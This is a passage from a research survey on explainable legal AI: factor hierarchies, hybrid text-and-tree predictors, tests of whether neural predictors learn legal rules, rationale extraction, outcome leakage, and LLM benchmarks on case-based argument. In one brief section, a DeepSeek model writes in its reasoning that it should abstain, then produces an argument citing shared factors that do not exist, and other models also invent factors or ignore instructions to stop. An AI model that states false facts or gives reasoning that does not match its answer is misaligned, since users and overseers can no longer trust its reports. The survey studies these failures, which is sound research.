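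The text layer works in three steps:

1. A language model called RoBERTa turns each passage of the facts into a vector.
2. A second model, BERT, combines these vectors into one for the whole document.
3. A small network uses that vector to give a yes-or-no answer about one node of the tree.

Each of the 57 nodes below the outcome has its own copy of steps 2 and 3.

To train the models, 27 final-year law students labelled 695 cases, and the experiments used 673 of them. The students read the part of each judgment that gives the court's legal reasoning, whereas the program receives only the facts. They marked each issue and intermediate factor as relevant and satisfied, relevant but not satisfied, or not relevant. The students agreed with each other moderately well (a kappa of about 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement).

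Labelling the leaf factors as well would have taken too long, so Mumford and colleagues calculated those labels. If a node has two leaves and needs only one of them, three combinations satisfy it. Each leaf is present in two of the three, so it receives two thirds of the weight that the students gave to "satisfied". No student looked for the leaf factors, so scores for those factors measure agreement with the calculated labels.

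The table gives the average results on cases not used in training. F1 is a single score, here out of 100, that accounts for both missed and false ascriptions.

| Level | Correct answers | Always giving the more common answer | F1 for ascribed nodes | F1 for random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues (5) | 81.0% | 78.9% | 55.0 | 32.8 |
| Intermediate factors (18) | 88.2% | 89.0% | 36.6 | 16.2 |
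| Leaf factors (34) | 88.2% | 90.0% | 38.2 | 14.8 |

Most factors are absent from most cases, so the percentage of correct answers is a poor measure of performance. Judging by the F1 scores, the models learned something, but not enough to support an explanation. The scores varied widely between nodes, from 0 to 71 among the intermediate factors, and were lowest for rare factors.

A more serious limitation is that Mumford and colleagues merged "satisfied" and "not satisfied" into one label. The program can therefore predict that the length of the proceedings will be relevant, but not whether they took too long. The tree can't produce an outcome without that second prediction, so the experiment tests only part of the hybrid and doesn't measure how accurately it predicts outcomes.

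An earlier version did produce outcomes. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2022), in a paper also called *Reasoning with Legal Cases*, described the technical design and compared the hybrid with a text model of the same kind that does not use the factors. The hybrid took about four hours to train, and the text model took five minutes. *Annotated insights into legal reasoning* describes the findings as preliminary and suggests that the hybrid performs better, especially when training data are sparse.

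That version had no factor labels to learn from. When the tree gave the wrong outcome, the program passed the error down the branches and adjusted the factors it was training towards. This can improve the predicted outcomes without the program learning what the factors mean. The two excuses for delay have the same effect on the outcome, so the program cannot learn to tell them apart from errors in the outcome alone. It could report that the applicant caused a delay when the court thought the delay was justified, and still predict the right winner. The students' labels were meant to reduce this problem, but they also stop one level above the leaves.

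A test on people shows how much of the difficulty lies in ascription. In *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task*, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023) asked 41 students to read the facts of Article 6 cases and judge whether the court had found a violation. The students were right 51% of the time, while answering "violation" every time would have scored 60%. Nineteen of them had the tree, which made them faster but hardly more accurate (51.4%, against 50.9% for the others). Students who had studied the Convention did no better than the rest.

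By contrast, models like this tree reach over 90% when people supply the factors. So the tree is little help to someone who cannot tell from the facts whether its conditions hold. Mumford and colleagues suspect that readers also need the leading cases the court relied on. That makes sense if precedents fix the switching points, because nobody can say whether four years is too long for a trial without knowing what the court has accepted before.

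A reader of the complete hybrid could check every step from the leaf factors to the outcome and see which factors the program had ascribed, but not how it got from the text to those factors. The text models produce attention weights, numbers that may indicate which passages mattered most, but in 2023 Mumford and colleagues had not yet examined whether the models picked out the right ones. Even the right passage may not explain why a factor applies. In 2021 the same group hoped that explanations from machine learning would work better for factors than for outcomes, because the conceptual gap between facts and factors is smaller. That is plausible for a factor like bribery. But for "delays justified", highlighting a paragraph about an overworked court doesn't tell the applicant why overwork is an excuse.

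### Drafting the factors themselves

The Liverpool system relies on experts to decide which factors exist. Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2024), in *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors*, use a language model to draft the list from courts' opinions. Their cases concern American traffic stops, which the police may prolong only if they reasonably suspect a crime. The factors bear on whether that suspicion was reasonable. The method could also pick up factors that courts have only recently begun to use, which a fixed list like CATO's would miss.

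A lawyer can compare the proposed list with the opinions and strike out anything that no court relied on, which is much less work than writing it from scratch. Why the model chose one grouping of facts over another remains closed, and the list leaves the ascription still to do. If "unusual nervousness" is a factor, someone must still decide whether a driver who fumbled for his licence was unusually nervous. (*Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) concerns a different question, whether signals for factors exist inside the models.)

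### LePREC: thousands of small questions

Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *LePREC*, present a program that judges whether a proposed legal issue is relevant to a dispute, meaning that it bears directly on the main controversy. The program uses a language model to answer many narrow questions and a simple formula to combine the answers. Bench-Capon's explanations sort factors under issues, so someone has to pick the issues first.

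The data come from 769 Malaysian contract cases. GPT-4o extracted the facts and suggested issues, and legal experts marked the suggestions as relevant or irrelevant. GPT-4o also wrote 2,486 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an issue is secondary to another one. Wang and colleagues call these factors, though unlike CATO's they favour neither party. For each proposed issue, a small language model estimates the probability that the answer to each question is yes. The program multiplies each probability by a learned weight and adds up the results:

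score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₄₈₆f₂₄₈₆,

where f is the probability of a yes and w the weight. A positive score means that the issue is relevant.

The best version of LePREC reached an F1 of 80.2 out of 100, compared with 57.8 for GPT-4o and 63.7 for the best of the other methods that judged relevance directly. The comparison somewhat favors LePREC, because its weights came from the experts' labels, while GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had only a definition of relevance. Still, the gain is large, and it came from a formula that anyone can inspect.

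The published example shows what such an inspection can turn up. After a warehouse fire, insurers refused to pay because they suspected arson, and the case reached Malaysia's Federal Court. The proposed issue was whether the insurance policy covered the damage. Experts marked it irrelevant, because the Federal Court was not deciding that question. These are five of the nine questions listed for LePREC's answer:

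| Question | Weight | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the issue within the Federal Court's jurisdiction? | −0.211 | No |
| Does it relate to established facts? | +0.122 | Yes |
| Was this dispute actually before the court? | −0.080 | No |
| Does it involve fresh findings of fact? | −0.080 | Yes |
| Is it a secondary issue? | −0.065 | Yes |

Wang and colleagues add up the weights regardless of the answers and get −0.417. They conclude that jurisdiction mattered most, as it did for the experts. But in their formula a confident "no" has a value near zero, so the first question should contribute almost nothing, and the nine questions would total about −0.13. The negative weight on jurisdiction would also mean that an issue within the court's jurisdiction is less likely to be relevant, which reverses the experts' reasoning. Perhaps the table lists contributions to the score and mislabels them as weights.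 Either way, the prediction was correct and the explanation looks plausible, but the explanation does not follow from the formula as stated.

The choice of questions is also unstable. When Wang and colleagues made the program select a small set of questions on each of five splits of the data, at most 13 questions appeared in all five of one method's sets, yet the different sets predicted about equally well. They infer that lawyers have no fixed checklist either. Two practitioners who reviewed 50 of the questions partly agreed. A Chinese litigator found that the questions on the core dispute matched his or her own reasoning almost entirely, while an Australian law professor rated the match at 2 out of 5 and said the real process is more intuitive. Both valued the list for its coverage. Because a slightly different sample might have led the program to select a different question, a large weight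 is only weak evidence that a question matters legally.

A lawyer can check each of LePREC's answers against the case file, which the Liverpool text models do not allow. But LePREC's formula uses the probability of each answer, and its predictions got worse when Wang and colleagues replaced the probabilities with yes or no. The formula therefore relies partly on differences such as that between a 60% yes and a 95% yes, which the language model does not explain.

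## Whether predictors trained on judgments use legal reasons

A factor explanation can justify a decision legally and still misdescribe the predictor. Suppose the law pays a benefit only to people of pensionable age whose husband or wife is in hospital, and a program refuses a woman of 40 who is not married to the patient. "She is too young, and she is not the patient's wife" fully justifies the refusal. But if the program learned only the rule about marriage, her age did not affect the prediction, and the program would pay a 40-year-old who was the patient's wife. IBP avoids this problem because the argument it prints is the computation that produced its prediction. With a closed predictor, somebody has to test which reasons it relies on.

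### Four rules out of six

The hospital benefit comes from Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*. He invented it so that he would know the rules exactly and could compare them with what a neural network learned from decided cases. An applicant qualifies only by meeting all six conditions:

1. A woman must be at least 60, and a man at least 65.
2. The applicant paid at least four of the last five contributions.
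3. The applicant is the patient's spouse.
4. The applicant is not absent from the UK.
5. The applicant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The hospital is less than 50 miles away for an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away for an out-patient.

A program generated 2,400 training cases, each with the 12 relevant facts and 52 irrelevant ones. Half of the applicants qualified. For the other half, the program made each condition fail in a sixth of the cases and filled in the remaining facts at random. Networks of three sizes classified about 99% of 2,000 new cases correctly.

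Bench-Capon next tested the three networks on applicants who met every condition except perhaps the one on age. Two accepted nearly all of them, even small children. The third gave age some weight but set the threshold far too low, and it was the least accurate on the ordinary test. None gave any weight to the distance rule.

Missing two rules lowered the networks' accuracy very little because most ineligible applicants also failed another condition. Of the 1,200 ineligible applicants in a set like this, the program picks 400 to fail on age or distance. Bench-Capon assumes that each of the other four conditions fails half the time by chance, so only 400 / 2⁴ = 25 of them pass all four. A classifier that applies only those four rules therefore gets 25 of 2,400 cases wrong and is about 99% accurate.

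In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021), Steging, Renooij and Verheij repeated the experiment with modern software and more data. They also tried Bench-Capon's remedy, a training set in which every ineligible applicant fails exactly one condition. The table shows the share of correct answers for their smallest network. In the age and distance tests, applicants meet every condition other than the one being tested.

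| Training cases | Ordinary test | Test with one failed condition | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 2,400 with one failed condition | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000 with one failed condition | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

Refusing everyone would score 57.5% on the age test and 50% on the distance test, so the network in the first row had learned essentially nothing about either rule. Twenty times as much ordinary data helped only a little. A program that ignored age and distance could also reach about the 99.8% in the third row, because in these data a random applicant has enough contributions only 19% of the time and little enough capital only 30% of the time. That score therefore doesn't show that the network knew all the rules.

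The redesigned training data worked much better, but only someone who already knows the rules can produce such data. Bench-Capon points out that a developer who doesn't know the rules cannot tell which kind of training data they have, because a network trained on either kind does well on test cases that resemble its training cases. He also suggests that real claims might look more like the redesigned set, since people who fail on every condition seldom apply. That is plausible for lawsuits too, but it is a guess that a high test score does not confirm.

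Steging and colleagues found the same problem with a real law. Under the Dutch Civil Code, someone must repair damage if five conditions hold, one of which is that the act can be imputed to that person, for example because it was their fault. Ten yes-or-no facts settle the question, which gives 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 500 cases got 98 to 99% of ordinary test cases right. On the 128 cases where the outcome depended only on imputability, they scored 91 to 94%, but answering "must repair" every time would have scored 87.5%. Steging and colleagues report that the largest network treated the act as imputable in 87.5% of the cases where, under the law, it was not. Its accuracy on this test implies about two thirds, but either figure means the network had largely failed to learn the condition. I estimate from the sampling that only about four of the 500 training cases would have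 turned on imputability alone.

In trade secret law, a predictor can learn little from a factor that seldom decides a case by itself, however important lawyers think the factor is.

Standard explanation tools only partly reveal such gaps. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied SHAP and LIME to the networks for the hospital benefit. For the network trained on 2,400 ordinary cases, SHAP gave distance about as little weight as the irrelevant facts, which correctly showed that the network had not learned the distance rule. For the network trained on 50,000, SHAP ranked both distance and the type of patient as important, but that network scored only 64% on the distance test, so it was using the right facts in the wrong way. A list of important features can therefore show that a predictor neglects a factor, but not that it treats the factor as the law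 does.

A factor explanation drawn from the six conditions would be even less informative, because the woman of 40 would get the same two reasons whichever network refused her.

### Faithful extracts that a lawyer rejects

Nobody has a complete list of the rules behind real judgments, so researchers often extract the passages that seem to drive a prediction and ask whether a lawyer would rely on them. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) did this for the European Court of Human Rights.

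The researchers first had to build a new dataset because earlier ones contained serious errors. In one, 3,549 training cases were labelled "no violation", but the court had made that finding in only 652 of them. Most of the others were inadmissible, so the court had never ruled on the merits. A predictor trained on those labels would partly learn which applications the court refuses to hear, so an explanation in terms of human rights would misdescribe what it had learned.

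Namazov and colleagues trained LEGAL-BERT, a language model for legal text, on a balanced set with 1,573 cases of each outcome. The model reached an F1 of 0.77 out of 1. They then compared two main ways of extracting passages. MaRC searches for a short set of passages that preserves the prediction when the rest of the text is masked, and whose removal weakens the prediction. ISR tries several simpler scoring methods on each case and keeps the passages whose removal changes the prediction most.

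Two measures of faithfulness follow from the same idea. Let p(x) be the classifier's confidence in its prediction when it reads the whole text x, p(R) its confidence in that prediction when it reads only the extract R, and p(x \ R) its confidence when it reads everything except the extract. Then

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(R)),

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(x) − p(x \ R)).

An extract is sufficient if the classifier stays confident with nothing else to read, and comprehensive if confidence falls without it. Because a classifier has some confidence even in a blank text, Namazov and colleagues adjust both measures. If b is the sufficiency of a completely masked text,

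normalised sufficiency = (sufficiency − b) / (1 − b),

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / (1 − b).

For example, suppose the classifier is 90% confident of a violation from the full text, 75% from the extract alone, 60% from the text without the extract and 50% from a blank text. Sufficiency is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85, comprehensiveness is 0.30, and b is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. The normalised scores are 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625 for sufficiency and 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 for comprehensiveness. Compared with a blank text, the full text raises confidence by 40 percentage points and the extract alone raises it by 25. Removing the extract from the full text lowers confidence by 30 points.

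The table compares MaRC and ISR with five simpler methods. The last two columns give the classifier's F1 on the extracts alone and on everything else.

| Method | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness | F1, extracts only | F1, extracts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
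| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Scaled attention | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

How faithful a method appears depends a good deal on the test. MaRC is clearly best on the first two measures. But random passages score 0.45 on comprehensiveness, so much of the effect comes from removing text, whatever it contains. The methods also extract different amounts of text. When Namazov and colleagues removed the same share of words for every method and retrained the classifier, plain attention did best and ISR beat MaRC.

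In the legal evaluation, one expert read the facts of ten cases where the court had found a violation and marked the passages that supported this outcome. A second expert then saw only the passages extracted by the first expert, ISR and MaRC, and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to infer one. ISR's passages neither supported a violation nor were enough to infer one in nine of the ten cases, and the same was true of MaRC's in seven. The first expert's passages were far more sufficient, although they contained about a quarter fewer words than MaRC's.

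Many of the programs' extracts were scraps such as "stated that, based" or parts of dates. These make the result harder to interpret, because a scrap may mean that the classifier relies on something legally irrelevant or that the extraction method cut a relevant fact in half. In *Bul'ková v. Slovakia*, which concerned a slow lawsuit over a flat, ISR's extract includes the applicant's year of birth and home town. MaRC's extract includes hearings that the court adjourned because the defendant stayed away, which a lawyer would mention in a complaint about delay.

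The result also comes from only ten cases and one final judge. An earlier round somewhat supports it. Several experts voted on each fragment from five other cases and accepted only 13 of MaRC's 159 and 8 of ISR's 170. Namazov and colleagues also tried replacing the second expert with language models, but the best agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.40), and the models were old.

A factor explanation would make the output much more readable, but it would not show whether the classifier used legal reasons. The explanation could cite an unreasonable delay caused by the state, and the expert would probably accept that as a reason. However, that reason would come from the information about Article 6 built into the explainer, while the classifier's prediction might have depended on the applicant's home town. To test whether the delay affected the prediction, one would have to remove the adjourned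 hearings from the text and check whether the predicted violation becomes less likely.

### Whether the cited precedents had any influence

The debate model supports a prediction with precedents from the predictor's training data, which could suggest that those cases shaped the prediction. In *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, Valvoda and Cotterell (2024) measured the influence of individual training cases on human rights predictors. They used influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if one training case had slightly more weight. Leaving out one case at a time and retraining would be more direct, but it would take far too long with over 8,000 training cases.

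They then compared the most influential cases with the ones judges had relied on. The correlation was 0.18 at best, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and it was no higher for predictors with a higher F1. Citations are an imperfect standard, since a judge never cites every relevant case. Still, a debate could include exactly the precedent a judge would choose, even if that precedent had almost no effect on the predictor. Influence scores would at least let a developer check how much each precedent in a debate affected the predictor.

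### Verdicts hidden in the facts

A predictor can also rely on the court's own conclusion if its input contains information that became available only with the decision. This is called leakage. It can be explicit, as when a summary of the facts says that a claim "succeeds", or implicit, as when it says that a party "failed to establish" something. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured the effect of leakage using 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which decides disputes between workers and employers.

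The predictors received a few words describing the claim, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts, about 80 words long. A language model had written the summaries from the published judgments, with instructions to leave out the outcome. Even so, at least one of two annotators found leakage in 289 of the 1,128 test claims. Nearly all the standard predictors did better on these claims than on the rest.

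The best predictor used 5,000 three-word phrases to predict a win, a loss or another result. Watson and colleagues used the language model DeepSeek to pick out the phrases that might reveal the outcome. It picked out 200 (4%), including "claimant failed to" and "sought to amend". They then ran three experiments with these phrases. The F1 scores in the table are out of 100 and averaged over the three outcomes.

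| Predictor | F1 |
|---|---|
| All phrases | 62.3 |
| Only the 200 revealing phrases | 56.1 |
| All phrases in training, the 200 masked in the test | 60.9 |
| The 200 masked before training | 61.6 |

A predictor using only the 200 phrases scored higher than legal experts, who read the same summaries and scored about 51. But masking those phrases before training lowered the score by less than one point, because other phrases carry much of the same information and a predictor can use them instead.

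Watson and colleagues conclude that useful legal information remains once the leakage is gone. That may be right, but some of the remaining 4,800 phrases may still reveal the outcome. A law professor and a doctoral student each classified 30 phrases and agreed on 73% of them, while DeepSeek agreed with the professor on only 53%. Conversely, some of the 200 phrases counted as revealing may not reveal the outcome. "Unauthorised deduction from" is one of them, but it ordinarily describes a claim for unpaid wages, and a predictor could legitimately learn that such claims often succeed. The retrained predictor's score on the 839 test claims without apparent leakage would be better evidence.

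Another way to avoid leakage is to use documents written before the judgment. Medvedeva and others tried this for the human rights court, and their predictor did worse. Watson and colleagues point out that this may be because early documents lack the verdict, but also because they may lack facts that the court relied on.

Leakage is a particular problem for factor explanations because it can make them look better than they are. The phrase "claimant failed to" may continue with "attend two meetings", which is a fact about the dispute, or with "show that the dismissal was unfair", which is the tribunal's conclusion. A predictor that counts three-word phrases treats both the same. An explanation added afterwards might cite the missed meetings whichever continuation appears, and because the predicted loss is correct, a lawyer checking it against the judgment would find nothing wrong. Before the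 hearing, however, nobody has written that the claimant failed to prove anything, so the predictor would lack a clue it had relied on, but the explanation would look just as convincing.

Factors can also leak the outcome. This may have happened with IBP's factors, which experts coded from judges' opinions. Masking phrases in the text would not remove hints from the factors.

### How to test for a single factor

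One can use Jacovi and Goldberg's deletion test to check whether a predictor depends on a factor such as bribery. The tester first removes apparent leakage from the test cases, then changes only the facts that establish the bribery. If merely rewording those facts changes the prediction, the predictor is reacting to the wording.

The SHAP results for distance show that a single change is not enough to establish that the predictor uses bribery as the law does. The test needs some cases in which bribery should decide the outcome and others in which it should not. The next table gives three such pairs based on Bribed. The expected winners follow from Bench-Capon's account of trade secret law, with the burden of proving misappropriation on the plaintiff.

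| Case | Winner with the bribery | Winner without it |
|---|---|---|
| Bribed | Plaintiff | Defendant |
| Bribed, with deception (F26p) added | Plaintiff | Plaintiff |
| Bribed, with disclosure in a public forum (F27d) added | Defendant | Defendant |

A predictor that adds some points for bribery might get the first pair right, but its confidence would also shift in the other two, where bribery makes no legal difference. A predictor that had learned how bribery bears on improper means would change its confidence a lot in the first pair and hardly at all in the others. Trusting the result would require many such pairs, built from different cases.

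Researchers should run this test on the predictor they want to explain. Retraining without the bribery instead shows whether the remaining facts are enough to predict the outcome. In the tribunal experiment, removing the phrases at test time hurt the original predictor more than training without them hurt a new one. Researchers can also use probes to find signals of a factor inside a language model, but those signals may not affect the output.

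Editing real cases is harder than editing a list of factors. A judgment may mention the bribe in several places, and deleting every mention can leave a text unlike any in the predictor's training data. The prediction may then change only because the text is unusual. Replacing the bribe with a lawful payment would usually be better than deleting it.

In his 1993 paper, Bench-Capon raises a more basic objection, that judging a network's reasons requires independent knowledge of the law. If experts have to supply the rules for the test, they might as well write a program that applies those rules. But a test needs far fewer rules than a complete program. Lawyers may disagree about how far security measures make up for the fact that a product can be reverse-engineered, and still agree that bribing an employee cannot restore the secrecy of a formula its owner has published. A predictor that gets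 that point wrong has not learned the law of trade secrets, whatever factors its explanation cites.

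## Language models and factors: what they represent and how they reason

A language model that predicts the winner of a case can also write an explanation in terms of factors. The explanation shows why the model made its prediction only if the prediction depended on those factors, and it justifies the decision only if the argument from them is also correct. Researchers have so far learned more about the quality of the arguments than about whether the predictions depend on the factors. They have also examined the internal workings of models for signs that they represent factors at all.

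### Signals for factors inside the models

In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Li Zhang and Kevin Ashley looked for CATO's 26 factors in three small open models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 2B. As a model processes a passage, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. For each factor, Zhang and Ashley trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations to predict whether the passage contains the factor. To test whether a single feature was enough to detect a factor, they also used sparse autoencoders, which re-express the activations using thousands of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time.

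They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random passage with the factor above a random passage without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The probes reached at least 0.998 for every factor in every model. With one selected feature per factor, the AUCs ranged from 0.86 to 1.00. Sets of five random features averaged only 0.53 to 0.58, so the result depends on choosing the right feature.

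However, a classifier that only counted words and pairs of words did nearly as well as the probes. Language models wrote the test passages, which are two to four sentences long and often repeat the same wording. Zhang and Ashley print four passages in which the plaintiff took no security measures (F19d), and three of them contain the phrase "on a shared drive with no access controls". A probe could detect F19d from that phrase even if the model had no general representation of a lack of security. The labels seem sound, since a human check confirmed 217 of 220. A harder test would keep the wording and change the legal facts, for example by having someone other than the plaintiff take the security measures.

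Some features also respond to more than one factor. In Qwen3-1.7B, the best single feature for F16d (the product can be reverse-engineered) is also the best for F25d (the defendant did reverse-engineer it). The difference matters in law because F16d bears on whether the information was valuable, and F25d on whether the defendant obtained it properly. A high AUC does not show that a feature distinguishes the two, because passages about F16d make up only about one in thirty of the negative examples for F25d. A classifier that could not separate the two factors would still score about 0.98 if it got everything else right, and the shared feature scored 0.95. The full probes scored higher than such a classifier could, so the models do contain information that separates the two factors, at least as these passages express them.

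The experiment does not show that a model uses this information. The three models made no legal predictions, and Zhang and Ashley did not suppress or amplify any feature to see whether the output changed. They suggest running that test, and also using the probes to diagnose errors. For example, if a model's summary of a case omits the security measures, a probe could help show whether the model failed to represent them or represented them but left them out.

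### Finding the differences that matter

A model may recognise every factor and still argue badly. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested whether models could use CATO's factor hierarchy to compare a new case with a precedent. They gave the models lists of factors instead of text, so that errors in reading the facts could not affect the results. There were three tasks, with 253 instances of each:

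1. List the distinctions between the two cases.
2. Decide whether a lawyer could emphasise a given distinction, and whether an opponent could downplay it.
3. List all the significant distinctions, meaning those that a lawyer could emphasise and an opponent could not downplay.

A lawyer can emphasise a distinction if it supports an abstract factor or issue that nothing in the other case supports for the same side. An opponent can downplay the distinction if something in the other case does support that point. Links in the hierarchy are strong or weak, and weak support does not count if the other side has a factor with a strong link to the same point.

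Bribed and Deceived each have four factors, like the cases in the test. The plaintiff can downplay both distinctions, the missing deception (F26p) and the reverse-engineerable product (F16d), with the same substitutions as in the debate model. So under the small hierarchy used earlier for Bribed, the correct answer to the third task is that there are no significant distinctions.

The models dated from 2025. The table gives the share of instances each got right.

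| Model | All distinctions | One distinction assessed | All significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.1% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 100% | 78.7% | 34.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77.1% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.8% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, non-reasoning version | 100% | 30.0% | 0% |

The third task is harder partly because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose a pair of cases has four distinctions, as in the example Zhang and colleagues discuss, and a model assesses each as accurately as in the second task. The reasoning version of Qwen3 would then get all four right 38% of the time, close to its actual score of 34% on the third task. GPT-5 would get all four right 72% of the time, but it scored only 23%. Accumulated errors on individual distinctions may therefore explain Qwen3's result,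 but GPT-5 evidently also had trouble doing the whole analysis at once.

In one comparison, gpt-oss-120b wrongly counted the identical products (F18p) in the new case as a significant distinction from a precedent that the defendant had won. It did not account for the invasive techniques (F22p) that the plaintiff in the precedent could show, which supported the same issue by another route through the hierarchy. An explanation based on this error would cite real factors and read well, but it would overstate how much stronger the new plaintiff's position was than the earlier plaintiff's.

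Zhang and colleagues also report that models produced more reasoning text for wrong answers than for right ones. GPT-5 used 45% more on the instances of the second task that it got wrong, though this may only mean that harder instances take longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the opposite pattern on both of the harder tasks. Either way, a long chain of reasoning does not guarantee a correct conclusion.

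Even a perfect score would not show that a model can find the distinctions that matter in law. In the worked example, the plaintiff in the precedent took no security measures (F19d) and lost. The new plaintiff also took none and had waived confidentiality (F23d), but the defendant knew that the information was confidential (F21p). The rules make F21p a significant distinction, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the precedent should perhaps not apply. On Bench-Capon's tree, however, taking no security measures defeats the claim of secrecy, so the new plaintiff loses even though the defendant knew the information was confidential. The tasks usefully test whether a model can follow the hierarchy, but a difference can be significant on one issue when another issue decides the case.

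Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are not a guide to current ability. The nearest recent evidence is from micro1's *LegalReasonBench*, a different kind of test that gives models long, realistic legal assignments. In its original evaluations, only Gemini 4 Argon (50.8%) and Claude Fable 5.1 (50.6%) scored above 50%, and no model met every criterion on any assignment. Current models evidently still leave things out of legal work, but the overall score doesn't show whether they would also miss a path through CATO's hierarchy.

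### Invented factors and impossible arguments

An explanation must also describe the cases accurately. In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues had eight models write three-step arguments of the kind that HYPO and CATO produced. The models received a new case and one precedent for each side, each given as a list of about twelve factors. GPT-4.1 then extracted the factors that each argument attributed to each case, and a program compared them with the lists. An argument counts as "faithful" here if it invents no factors, even if it doesn't report how a model reached a prediction.

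All eight models scored over 90% for avoiding invented factors when an argument was possible. The score somewhat understates how often models make false attributions, because it divides the number of false attributions by the number of factors in the three cases, including those the argument didn't mention. The reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 91.7% in the standard test, but it mentioned only 61% of the available factors, so about one in eight of its attributions was false, or roughly three per argument. For GPT-4o, about one attribution in 240 was false.

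In the same test, the models mentioned between 42% and 85% of the available factors. A good explanation is selective, so leaving some out can be a strength. But when arguing for the plaintiff, Llama 3 8B left out a factor (F7p) that favoured the plaintiff and that the new case shared with the plaintiff's precedent.

The last test used 30 sets of cases in which the new case had no factor in common with either precedent. The prompt told the models to say so and stop. GPT-4o stopped in 26 of the 30, QwQ-32B in 17, and three models in none. When the models did not stop, they usually wrote an argument, much as the proponent in Prakken and Ratsma's debate can always find a reply. A reader of that debate can see when a reply is empty, but a spurious argument from a language model looks like any other argument.

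In one failure, a DeepSeek model correctly wrote in its reasoning that it should stop if the cases shared no factors. It then wrote an argument anyway, claiming that the new case and the plaintiff's precedent shared two factors (F6p and F21p), although they shared none. A reader who took the written reasoning as an account of how the model reached its answer would have been misled.

These models were available in May 2025, and most were weak even then. The rates have probably improved, but the method is still useful because a program can check every factor attributed to a case without a lawyer.

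### Leaving the argument to a program

An ordinary program computed the correct answers for the hierarchy tasks, so a language model need not do that part of the work. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) divides the work this way. It starts from the method of Čyras and colleagues, in which past cases serve as arguments that attack each other, and the surviving arguments determine the outcome. That method needs a list of factors for every past case, whereas the new version leaves past cases as ordinary text and needs a list only for the new case.

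For each past case, a language model decides whether the new case's factors cover everything relevant in the past one. If they do, the model extracts the factors that the two cases share. An ordinary program then builds the attacks and works out the result. Since the method extracts factors only when a new case needs them, it could identify a factor that nobody had thought of when the earlier cases were decided.

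Fungwacharakorn and colleagues tested this on invented credit card applications with ten possible factors, such as a stable job or a history of late payments. They counted an answer as correct if it matched what the original method would produce from perfect factor lists. When the new application had six factors, the hybrid with GPT-4o was right 24 to 46% of the time, depending on the default outcome. Giving GPT-4o all the cases in a single prompt worked better, at 54 to 64%. When the new application had all ten factors, the hybrid was right 96 to 98% of the time and the single prompts 18 to 80%.

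They infer that symbolic reasoning becomes more important as the number of factors grows. A simpler explanation for much of the hybrid's improvement is that it did well when the language model had little left to decide. The models tended to say that a past case was relevant when it was not. That mistake is frequent when an application has six of the ten factors, because only about one past case in sixteen is relevant, but it becomes impossible with all ten, since every past case is then relevant.

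With a single prompt, the model sometimes counted the factors for and against approval, even when told to ignore which side they favoured and follow the rules of the debate. The hybrid's last step has to follow those rules, so its record of attacks and defences faithfully describes how it got from the extracted factors to the outcome. But the step from text to factors is as opaque as in Mumford and colleagues' hybrid, and even for relevant past cases, the extracted factors were right only about 80% of the time.

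### Telling a model what the dispute is about

If issues settle the outcome, a model might reason better if it is given the issues in dispute. *To Judge or Not to Judge* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 Chinese civil cases. Judges in these cases record the main points of contention, about two per case, such as whether a payment was a loan. In the main test of outcome prediction, the models received the parties' claims, the facts the court had found and the relevant statutes, and had to predict whether the court would accept all, some or none of the plaintiff's claims.

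The table gives F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the three outcomes, for the five commercial models. For the last column, each model first had to assess how the facts and the law bore on each issue, then combine its assessments.

| Model | Issues not given | Issues given | Issues assessed one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.5 | 51.0 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4o | 52.9 | 50.5 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.3 | 53.5 | 62.8 |
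| Grok 4 | 45.1 | 50.2 | 55.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.9 | 66.3 | 67.9 |

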